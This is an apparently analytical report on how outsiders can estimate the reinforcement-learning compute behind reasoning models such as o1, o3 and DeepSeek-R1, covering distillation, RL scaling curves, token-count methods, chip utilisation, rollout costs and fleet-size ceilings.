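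Epoch AI drew a looser inference from the same evidence. It reasoned that o1, and especially o3, could well have used more RL compute, since two developers with fewer chips than OpenAI had already run RL at more than 10^23 FLOP. This is a reasonable argument about how much compute leading developers could have put into RL. It would set a lower bound on what they did use only if nobody could reach o1's level with less, and some models have come close with hardly any RL.

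### How models reach the same score with different amounts of RL

Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes the least compute of any way to make a reasoning model. Nvidia's smallest Llama-Nemotron model, Nano, has 8 billion parameters and went through no reasoning RL. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, largely written by stronger models, it solved 62.5% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, against 10% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition through RL that took 101,000 GPU-hours. An outsider who saw only Nano's score might assume that its training had included a sizeable fraction of that much RL.

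Fine-tuning on R1's outputs brought Llama-Nemotron Ultra close to R1's performance before its RL run began. The 140,000 GPU-hours of RL then took it past R1 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Someone who assumed that models with similar scores had used similar amounts of RL would have estimated Ultra's almost exactly, but only by coincidence, because Nvidia's RL improved a model that had already learned to reason, while DeepSeek's taught a model to do so.

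DeepSeek-V3's post-training included distilling reasoning ability from the R1 series, yet all of it took only 5,000 GPU-hours, about a thirtieth of the total for R1. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from o3-mini's outputs, used less than 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that one can infer little about how much reasoning training a model had from a good benchmark score alone.

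The objection is weaker for o1 than for later models, because o1 was the first prominent reasoning model and OpenAI had no rival's reasoning to copy. The Llama-Nemotron team argues that distillation limits the student to roughly the teacher's level. If so, a model that beats every available teacher must get some of its ability elsewhere, such as from RL or a better base model. But the teacher may be the same company's larger, unreleased model. The released model's final run could then be small even though the company used a lot of compute on RL for the teacher.

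Starting from another developer's reasoning model has much the same effect as distillation. On Chen and colleagues' set of benchmarks, Thomson-1.0-Large averaged 78.5%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5%. Matching the two models on this average would suggest that Opus 4.8 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of RL. But Qwen3.5, the model Thomson Reuters started from, already scored 73.0%, so the added compute accounts for only the last 5.5 points. The match also depends on the choice of benchmarks, because the average favours legal and tax work. On coding, Thomson-1.0-Large scored 39.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 57.4%.

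Even without distillation, the RL compute needed to reach a given performance depends heavily on the base model. Khatri and colleagues ran the same RL recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters and on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used. If a closed model had a similar advantage over its open analogue, using the analogue's RL compute as an estimate would overstate the closed model's by a factor of six.

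Differences in chip budgets, by contrast, probably make estimates based on these analogues too low for the richest companies. Nvidia's researchers cited limited resources as one reason for running reasoning RL on only the largest of their three models, and Thomson Reuters never had more than 368 B200s available. Developers like these may stop while more RL would still help, whereas a company with far more chips can keep going. Epoch AI noted that it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek or OpenAI was more efficient, because DeepSeek had a strong incentive to economise but OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

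### The ScaleRL study

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to make RL as predictable as pretraining, where developers routinely forecast the results of large runs from small ones. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. During each run, they regularly measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a curve to the results:

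R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, close to a value they report for their best recipe, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid. At ten times C_mid it has made 99%, so tripling compute from there would barely raise the score.

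The team tested one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed each choice separately in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that it still helped alongside the others. Finally, they ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model and for about 50,000 on Scout.

Curves fitted to early results predicted later ones well. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the next 50,000. On Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000, and in the 16,000-hour tests the first 8,000 were enough to predict the rest. Three repeat runs gave an error margin of about 0.02 for A. The team usually left out the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits less stable.

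These are real forecasts, but they cover only a factor of two or three in compute and hold the model, data and recipe fixed. They are useful to a developer deciding whether to extend its own run, but much less useful to an outsider trying to explain a tenfold increase between two products.

### Why a score does not reveal compute

It is tempting to use the ScaleRL curve in reverse. Solving the formula for compute gives

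C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

To solve for C, an outsider would need to know a rival's score, R, and also its ceiling, A, which varies between recipes. In one of Khatri and colleagues' tests, just switching the calculation of the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

Suppose a rival's model began at a pass rate of 0.25 and now scores 0.51, and B is 2. If its recipe has the higher ceiling, the formula gives an RL compute of 1.6 times C_mid. With the lower ceiling (A = 0.52), it gives 5.1 times C_mid, more than three times as much. Even an outsider who knew the recipe would have trouble estimating compute from a score near the ceiling. Raising A from 0.52 to 0.54, which is within the study's error margin, lowers the estimate from 5.1 to 2.9 times C_mid. If A is 0.50, the formula has no solution, because the model's score is already above the ceiling.

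C_mid is just as uncertain. Some of the changes in the study left the ceiling roughly the same but let the model approach it faster, one of them just by reducing the time chips spent waiting for each other. Two companies could therefore have the same A and the same score but use different numbers of GPU-hours.

The curves of different recipes can also cross. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up with a higher pass rate. Larger batches had a similar effect. So early in training, the model with the lower score may have the better recipe and may have used just as much compute, which means that scores don't reliably show even which of two companies used more compute.

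*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem within a single recipe. The study used about 120,000 H200-hours to test how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts between attempts per problem, problems per batch and update steps. With few attempts per problem, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, while with many it kept improving for longer. In one of the main experiments, there was no further benefit beyond about 512 attempts. The same number of rollouts can therefore produce different scores depending on how the developer divides them. The results also depended on how the base model and the set of problems interacted, and outsiders know little about either for a closed model.

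Outsiders also don't see the scores that the ScaleRL curve describes. The curve tracks pass rates on held-out problems from the same collection as the training set, whereas companies publish results on public benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that the two tended to rise together, but they doubted that public benchmarks were the right measure for studying predictable scaling. With smaller batches, for instance, benchmark results stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising.

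OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 plots scores against compute, but it does not show where scores would level off. Epoch AI observed that such charts look roughly like straight lines when the compute axis is logarithmic. The middle of a ScaleRL curve also looks roughly straight on that axis, whatever the curve's ceiling.

### A law for dividing compute between pretraining and RL

ScaleRL treats the pretrained model as given. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pretraining the model and running RL on it. A general answer would help outsiders estimate RL compute, because they can often estimate a model's total training compute more easily. If the best share for RL were 28%, for example, a developer that divided 10^26 FLOP optimally would spend 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP on RL.

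The team used chess because running enough experiments with large language models to answer this would be extremely expensive. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning traces, which consist of possible continuations written out as moves, and ran RL on chess puzzles. They studied 36 combinations of pretraining and RL in detail.

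Most of these runs were too short to show a ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore replaced the ScaleRL curve with a straight-line approximation:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first try, and C is RL compute. The first term is the expected R at a reference 10^20 FLOP of RL, and it depends on the pretraining loss L. The function g gives the improvement in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, D.

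Lower pretraining loss strongly predicted better results after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high RL compute. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined these relationships with an established formula for pretraining loss and simulated budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. In the simulations, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

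Extrapolating from there to a frontier model means extending the straight line at least five orders of magnitude beyond the largest simulated budget. The line cannot hold that far, because a model cannot solve more than 100% of the puzzles. If a model solved half of them at 10^20 FLOP of RL and gained ten percentage points with each tenfold increase, it would reach that limit at 10^25 FLOP. Shen and colleagues already saw the approximation fail on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were approaching their ceiling, and they present the law as a local trend.

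The optimal RL share also doesn't match the disclosed runs, which vary too much for any single share to fit. Between 50 million and 680 million parameters, the optimal share rises by about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Continuing that trend to R1's 37 billion active parameters gives about 40%. DeepSeek's RL, including R1-Zero, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra was 0.4%, while Cursor's training may have made up three quarters of Composer 2's total compute.

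Part of the mismatch arises because the law describes what a developer should do, while real companies have other constraints. Nvidia, like Cursor, did not pay to pretrain its base model, and DeepSeek was using a new method for the first time. The best share of compute for RL also depends on the goal. When Shen and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, RL helped much less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

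To see whether the findings apply outside chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and longer pretraining led to faster improvement. This supports the two relationships but does not test the 20–28% share, because all the checkpoints came from one small model.

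The link between pretraining and RL seems to hold in much larger models. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing pretraining loss improved the model's later performance in RL. A closed model with a stronger base may therefore have needed less RL than an open model to reach the same score. Correcting analogue estimates for this would require the closed model's pretraining loss on comparable text and a version of Shen and colleagues' law fitted to models of its size.

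## Can RL compute be worked out from token counts and inference speed?

The amount of text a model generates during RL depends on only four numbers:

tokens = steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × tokens per rollout

An outsider who knows or can guess the token count and inference speed can estimate RL compute without a comparable open model or a benchmark score. Multiplying the number of tokens by the FLOP per token, usually 8N to 10N for a model with N active parameters, gives the run's total operations. Dividing the number of tokens by the number one chip generates per second gives the chip time spent on generation. The two results can suggest quite different run sizes, because chips doing RL achieve only a small fraction of their peak speed.

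Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the compute budget, so an outsider cannot safely assume that a large run used the same number as a small one.

### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft then gave it a short RL run on mathematics problems and released the result as Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Each RL step used 64 problems with 8 rollouts per problem, and the released weights come from step 90, which makes 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, or about 460 million tokens in total, and counted 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

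6 × (14 × 10^9) × (4.6 × 10^8) ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

The average response length is the only guessed input. Epoch AI picked 10,000 tokens by eye as the midpoint of a chart of response lengths, and noted that the true average might differ. Microsoft cut responses off at 31,744 tokens, so the rollouts contained at most 1.5 billion tokens.

The multiplier of six FLOP per parameter per token is a little low, because it covers the update but not generating the rollouts or running the reference model that Microsoft's training objective required. At 10NT, the central estimate rises to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP and the ceiling is 2 × 10^20. Microsoft also continued the run to at least step 125 before choosing the version from step 90, so the whole run was about 40% longer than the part that produced the released weights. Even so, the run was small compared with the fine-tuning before it, which took about 1.3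 × 10^21 FLOP on 16 billion tokens.

### Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1

Ege Erdil used the same method on a much larger run, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published in January 2025, soon after R1's release. DeepSeek's paper did not yet give several of the inputs, so he took them from charts and the company's earlier work.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
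| Active parameters | 37 billion | DeepSeek's disclosure |
| Update steps | 8,000 | Charts in the R1 paper |
| Average tokens per rollout | 4,000 | Chart in the R1 paper |
| Prompts per step | 1,024 | Guess from earlier DeepSeek work |
| Rollouts per prompt | 64 | Guess from earlier DeepSeek work |
| Updates per batch of rollouts | 1 | Guess from earlier DeepSeek work |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | Calculation from the model's architecture |
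| Utilisation | 23% of the 8-bit peak | Assumed equal to V3's pretraining |

These inputs imply 524 million rollouts and about 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying the tokens by 37 billion parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token gives roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 23% utilisation, the run would have needed about 490,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1 million at $2 per hour.

Erdil's multiplier of 8 equals the standard one, but he reached it differently. In DeepSeek's architecture, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the weights do once a text reaches several thousand tokens, so he doubled the usual 2 FLOP for generation to 4. He then added 4 for the backward pass but did not count a separate forward pass during the update. Including that forward pass would have brought the total to at least 10.

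Erdil was most uncertain about the number of prompts per step and thought 512 quite plausible, which would have halved his result. DeepSeek later disclosed 32 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, so the uncertainty was far larger than a factor of two. Erdil also knew that R1 had gone through a second phase of RL after R1-Zero. He could have doubled his figure to include it, but he kept $1 million for both phases together because he thought that estimate was about as likely to be too high as too low.

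Erdil checked the cost estimate against DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, or $0.30 with a temporary discount, so 2 trillion tokens would have sold for $2.2 million or $600,000, which is consistent with a cost of around $1 million. He also checked that the run could have finished in a reasonable time. With 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens each, the model had to generate 32 million tokens one after another, which takes 7 to 8 days at the 50 tokens per second that DeepSeek's public service achieved.

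Neither check could have exposed a mistake in the batch size. The price check starts from the same 2 trillion tokens and only tests the conversion to dollars, while the time check uses only steps and length. The $1 million figure was later repeated without its caveats. A later Epoch AI article, for example, contrasted it with the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies often spent on pretraining a model, without mentioning that the batch size was a guess.

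### Why RL uses chips poorly

DeepSeek's chips were probably less productive in RL than in pretraining, mainly because the speed of reading from memory limits token generation. Erdil assumed they were equally productive. An H200 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second but can read only 4.8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it reaches its peak speed only if it performs about 200 operations for every byte it reads. Generating a token takes two operations per active weight, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. A chip working on a single rollout therefore performs about one operation per byte and runs at around 0.5% of its peak.

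Generating many rollouts at once solves this, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In principle, about 200 simultaneous rollouts would be enough for a model that uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each part of the network may process only one token in 8 or one in 32, so the system needs 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts at once.

Each unfinished rollout also needs its own memory for the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model stores so it can attend to earlier tokens. If a long rollout needs 10 gigabytes, 1,600 of them need 16 terabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes in total, part of which holds the weights. A developer can spread the work over many servers, but then the servers must exchange data for every token.

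Pretraining avoids this problem because the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. The update stage of RL can also process tokens in parallel. Only generation has to go one token at a time, and it often uses most of the chips.

Inference speed also depends on the model's architecture. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its stored results to save memory, but this requires more arithmetic during generation. As a result, Erdil points out, its speed on long texts depends on arithmetic rather than on memory, which is unusual among language models. Outsiders rarely know whether a closed model uses a similar design.

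Chips also spend time idle. Rollouts in the same batch differ widely in length, and the chips that generated the short ones may sit idle until the longest one ends. A model writing software also pauses while its code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is usually on servers without AI chips. SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that slow rollouts can also leave the models that check answers idle, unless the developer gives them other tasks to run.

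Many developers run generation and updates on separate groups of chips, usually called the generator and the trainer. The trainer runs out of rollouts if the generator is too slow, but if it is too fast, rollouts pile up and become outdated before the trainer uses them. The right split between the two groups changes during a run because RL tends to make responses longer.

### Utilisation in practice

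In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) measured these losses in a series of RL runs for SemiAnalysis. They trained open models with open-source software, mostly on programming tasks. In every run, generation was the bottleneck and the trainer was idle much of the time.

| Model | Trainer / generator chips | Time the trainer waited | Notable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 / 192 H200 | 30% | Long responses of very uneven length |
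| GLM-5 | 128 / 128 H200 | 74% | Too many easy problems |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32–48 / 24 GB300 | 30–60% | Growing responses and slow sandboxes |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, shorter batches | 32 / 64 H200 | 60% | Long responses and frequent tool use |

In the first run, the generator started more rollouts than the trainer needed and discarded the unfinished ones, 60% of the total, once it had enough. For 55% of the problems in the GLM-5 run, all of the model's attempts were correct, so it learned nothing from those rollouts. The trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as the generator delivered useful ones.

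For the first run, the team also reports a utilisation of 10.5%, but only for the 64 trainer chips. Utilisation across the whole system was probably much lower, because generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, and the generator had three times as many chips. If the 10.5% already allows for waiting time, the 256 chips ran at about 3.5% of their peak. Counting discarded rollouts as if they had been complete raises this to just under 5%.

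DeepSeek disclosed enough for a similar calculation for R1-Zero. Its 5.3 million rollouts would contain 21 to 53 billion tokens if they averaged 4,000 to 10,000 tokens each. At 10NT, that is 0.8 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at their 16-bit peak over the run's 101,000 GPU-hours, which implies utilisation of roughly 2–5%. Counting attention would raise this somewhat. Even if every rollout had reached the length limits reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, utilisation would be only about 21% before counting attention. The run therefore probably used several times less compute than the 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP estimated by assuming 30% utilisation.

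Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining but only 5–20% for RL. Their appendix, however, gives the RL range in their simulation as 1–10%. The logarithmic midpoints of the two RL ranges are 10% and about 3%, so using the lower range roughly triples the estimated chip-hours for a given number of operations. The SemiAnalysis run and R1-Zero both fit the lower range better.

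These low figures may not represent what leading companies achieve. The SemiAnalysis team used at most 256 chips and publicly available software, while companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL have strong reason to tune their systems more carefully. R1-Zero was DeepSeek's first large run of its kind. A well-run system at a leading company might well reach 10% or more, although nobody outside these companies has measured one.

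If the true utilisation is 5%, assuming 30% makes a FLOP estimate based on chip-hours six times too high. An outsider who starts from token counts can estimate FLOP without a utilisation figure, but needs one to convert the estimate to chip-hours or dollars, and assuming 30% would then make the result six times too low.

### What asynchronous training recovers

In the simplest form of RL, the generator stops while the trainer updates the model, and the trainer stops until the next batch of rollouts is complete. Asynchronous training lets both work at once. Finished rollouts enter a queue, and the trainer takes a batch as soon as enough have arrived, without waiting for longer rollouts to finish. After updating the model, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator, which switches to them in the middle of its unfinished rollouts.

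The price is that the trainer learns from rollouts that older versions of the model produced, at least in part. Engineers call this lag staleness and measure it as the number of updates between a rollout's first token and its use in training. Too much of it can make the results worse. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derived a formula for the average lag. When generation is slower than training, it is

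staleness = C × M / B + ρ

C is the number of rollouts in progress and B is the number in each update. M is the average length of the longest rollout in a group divided by the average length of all rollouts. ρ is the generator's speed relative to the trainer's. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter model, C was 120, B was 240, M was 1.42 and ρ was 0.63. The formula gives 1.34 updates, and the measured value was 1.26.

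The average length of the rollouts does not appear in the formula, because longer rollouts increase generation time and update time by the same factor and the two effects cancel. Unevenness in the lengths does matter, so the cancellation helps developers who train agents on long tasks only if most attempts at a task take a similar time.

Some waiting is deliberate, because moving chips from the trainer to the generator would reduce it but make the rollouts staler. Dong and colleagues advise keeping generation slightly slower than training, since the reverse makes rollouts staler for the same speed. Under the formula, the trainer waits 30% of the time when ρ is 0.7. The first SemiAnalysis run had a ratio of about 0.7 (1.95 rollouts per second delivered against 2.75 that the trainer could process), and its trainer did wait 30% of the time.

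Other methods recover some of the remaining time. DeepSeek had its system check answers while the model was still generating others, and it used speculative decoding, in which a component that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them at once. Some systems save an unfinished rollout and resume it in a later batch. For software tasks, this means keeping the sandbox open with the model's half-finished edits. A newer version of the model then has to continue work it did not begin, and the SemiAnalysis team suspected that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

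Asynchronous training mainly reduces waiting. It does not make memory faster, so utilisation stays well below pretraining levels even when no chip is idle. The 30–74% waiting times also show that it cannot make up for a generator that is too small or a badly chosen set of problems.

### The limit on steps

More chips can generate more rollouts at once, but they do little to shorten a single rollout, because each token depends on the ones before it. In synchronous training, a step cannot end before its longest rollout does. This limits the number of steps that fit into a run, whatever the developer's budget:

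maximum steps = length of run ÷ time for the longest rollout

The weights of a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active, take up 2 terabytes in 8-bit form. Four servers with eight H200s each can hold the weights and leave room for about 200 long rollouts. Reading a chip's whole memory takes about 25 milliseconds. If each server holds a quarter of the network's layers, a token passes through all four in turn, which takes about 100 milliseconds and gives 10 tokens per second for each rollout. Speculative decoding might raise this to 40 if the model accepts four tokens per pass.

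The 200 rollouts then produce 8,000 tokens per second, or 250 per chip. Each token takes 2 × 250 billion operations, so the servers perform 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s out of a maximum of 3.2 × 10^16, a utilisation of about 12% even with no waiting. At 40 tokens per second, a rollout of 50,000 tokens takes 1,250 seconds. Three months, or roughly 8 million seconds, is enough for 6,400 steps of that length.

| Longest rollout, tokens | Time at 40 tokens per second | Steps in three months |
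|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 32,000 |
| 50,000 | 21 minutes | 6,400 |
| 500,000 | 3.5 hours | 640 |

These figures leave out the update and any time the model spends waiting for tools. In one SemiAnalysis run, one rollout took 7,500 seconds. If every step included a rollout that slow, only about 1,100 steps would fit in three months. Tasks in which a model operates a computer often last several hours, which would reduce the number of steps to several hundred.

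DeepSeek got around the limit when training R1-Zero by generating 8,192 rollouts at a time and dividing them among 16 updates. The run's 10,400 steps therefore needed only 650 rounds of generation. The run took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout that reached the initial maximum length of 32,768 tokens would have taken 11 minutes, so the longest rollouts may well have accounted for much of that time.

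Asynchronous training loosens the limit further, because the trainer can make several updates while a long rollout is still in progress. The limit then depends on the maximum lag allowed, which was 16 updates in the first two SemiAnalysis runs. If a 1,250-second rollout can span 16 updates, the trainer can make one every 78 seconds, or about 100,000 in three months. A developer would rarely want that many, so rollout length does not limit the number of updates in most asynchronous runs.

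Even the synchronous limit only caps the number of steps, so it is less useful to outsiders than it looks. A developer with more chips can put more rollouts into each step. If every rollout is 50,000 tokens long, the hypothetical model's 6,400 steps would take 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 8NT with 4,096 rollouts per step, and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same three months with 65,536. To get a ceiling on compute from the limit, outsiders also have to know how large a batch is worth using.

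### The price of an agentic rollout

Analysts sometimes use a price per rollout instead of token counts, especially for coding agents. Published figures differ by up to a factor of 75.

The high figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They assumed 500,000 tokens per rollout and xAI's price for Grok 4 of $15 per million output tokens, which gives $7.50 per rollout. At 64 rollouts per task, one pass through a task costs $480, and reusing the task five times brings the total to $2,400. They concluded that companies should be willing to spend thousands of dollars to create each task. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it benefits if customers accept a high figure.

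A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gives a corresponding figure of $0.10 to $1 per long rollout. With 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, training on a hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000. One reader objected that this was 10 to 100 times too low.

Much of the gap comes from rollout length. Erdil and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that transcripts for advanced tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens. The 500,000 figure was a projection for a year later, based on fivefold annual growth. At the length they observed, the same method gives $1.50. Typical rollouts are probably shorter than those for the hardest software tasks, since companies also train on many smaller problems.

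The remaining difference comes mostly from the price assigned to each token. Erdil and colleagues used the public price because a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. That price is a sensible basis for deciding how much to spend on tasks, but it overstates compute because it includes a profit margin. If the public price is three times the cost of running the chips, a rollout of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50, well inside the lower range. Charging every token at the output price probably adds to the overestimate, because an agent's transcript includes text that it only read, such as error messages and files.

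The hypothetical model provides an independent check on the cost of a rollout. At $2 per chip-hour, its 32 chips cost $64 per hour. They generate 29 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost about $2.20. A rollout of 100,000 tokens therefore costs $0.22, and one of 500,000 tokens costs $1.10, or about $4.40 without speculative decoding. The lower range seems right for 2025 rollouts, but very long rollouts on a large model could cost several dollars each. These figures cover only generation and assume that the chips are never idle.

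Prices also go out of date. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. A company training its newest model will not see the full saving, because it usually moves on to a larger model or harder tasks. Still, a price from August 2025 needs adjusting before it is applied to a run in late 2026. The price used changes the estimate greatly, since $100 million buys 13 million rollouts at $7.50 each but a billion at $0.10.

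### Which input matters most

Suppose the hypothetical model goes through 1,000 steps of RL, with 4,096 rollouts per step and an average of 50,000 tokens per rollout. The run generates about 205 billion tokens and takes 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 8NT. The table compares the inputs by changing one at a time.

| Input | Low and high values | Resulting FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per step | 512 to 65,536 | 5.1 × 10^22 to 6.6 × 10^24 | 128 |
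| Steps | 100 to 6,400 | 4.1 × 10^22 to 2.6 × 10^24 | 64 |
| Tokens per rollout | 10,000 to 500,000 | 8.2 × 10^22 to 4.1 × 10^24 | 50 |
| Active parameters | 50 to 500 billion | 8.2 × 10^22 to 8.2 × 10^23 | 10 |
| FLOP per token | 5N to 12N | 2.6 × 10^23 to 6.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 |
| Utilisation | 1% to 20% | No change, but 20 times the chip-hours at 1% | 1 |

Rollouts per step has the widest range. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, R1-Zero and two of the SemiAnalysis runs all used 512, while Erdil's inputs for R1 imply 65,536. It is also the hardest to check from outside. The length of the finished model's typical answers gives some indication of rollout length, and the dates of a run limit the number of steps, but nothing about the finished model shows how many rollouts each step used.

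Combining all the extremes would overstate the uncertainty. A synchronous run with rollouts of 500,000 tokens has time for about 640 steps in three months, not 6,400, and a developer that uses very large batches may need fewer steps. Still, the number of rollouts is the number of steps times the batch size, and it remains uncertain by a factor of several thousand. The token method therefore gives only a guess for a closed model. If a developer published the total number of tokens its model generated during RL, that figure would replace the three most uncertain inputs, and the remaining inputs would leave the FLOP estimate uncertain by a factor of about 24.

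## What ceiling do release dates and cluster sizes set?

Release dates and chip counts are easier to find than token counts. If RL for a new model starts only after the release of the previous one, the whole run has to fit between the two dates. The length of that release interval and the number of chips then limit the run's compute:

ceiling = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds between releases × share of the chips one run could take

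Take 100,000 H100s, about the size of the largest training clusters of 2024, and an interval of three months, or 7.8 million seconds. If every chip works on the run at its 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the ceiling is

10^5 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

At a more realistic RL utilisation of 5–20%, the same cluster performs 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. Only the figure for 100% utilisation is a ceiling, because actual utilisation could exceed 20%.

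The size of one cluster isn't a firm limit either, because RL can use several sites at once. In pretraining, the chips must exchange large amounts of data at every step, which makes long distances a problem. RL rollouts are independent of each other, so servers in different places can generate them and send back little more than text. The trainer must also send its new weights to those servers. For the hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, sending the 2 terabytes of weights takes 40 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. That delay is small compared with the 20 minutes or so that the model takes to generate a rollout of 50,000 tokens.

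A safer ceiling is therefore based on the developer's entire fleet, meaning all the AI chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 amounted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning its chips had the same combined peak FLOP/s as that many H100s. In three months, such a fleet could perform 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP at full utilization, or 7 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 5–20% utilization.

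This ceiling is very loose. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, 132 days later. Its fleet between those dates was smaller, probably around 460,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a ceiling of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at full use. The estimates for o3 based on DeepSeek's R1 ranged from 4 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling is about 350 times the highest estimate at full use, and 17 times at 5% utilisation.

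### Where the chip counts come from

No leading developer publishes a full inventory of its chips. The best substitute is electrical power, and OpenAI is the only one of these companies to have disclosed its capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to chips using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of chip generations. By this estimate, each H100-equivalent used about 1,900 watts in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, while its electrical capacity grew less than tenfold.

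Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's power figure covers only chips, servers and network equipment. If it covers the whole facility, including cooling, the number of chips would be up to 30% lower.

Spending provides a second way to estimate fleet size. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 8 billion hours, enough to run about 910,000 H100s all year. A fleet that grew at a constant rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents would have averaged about 900,000 over the year. The method is less precise than this match suggests, since at $3 per GPU-hour the same bill would cover only 610,000 H100s.

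OpenAI's total leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips might add 25% to the total, and at most 50%. They don't affect a ceiling on RL, because OpenAI has no operational control over them.

The evidence for the other developers is more indirect. The table lists the explorer's estimates for December 2025, the main evidence Epoch AI discussed in May 2026, and the ceiling for three months of full use.

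| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main evidence | Ceiling, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Its own power figures | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's total, less cloud and other uses | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | A rival's memo, cloud spending and one large site | 9.3 × 10^27 |
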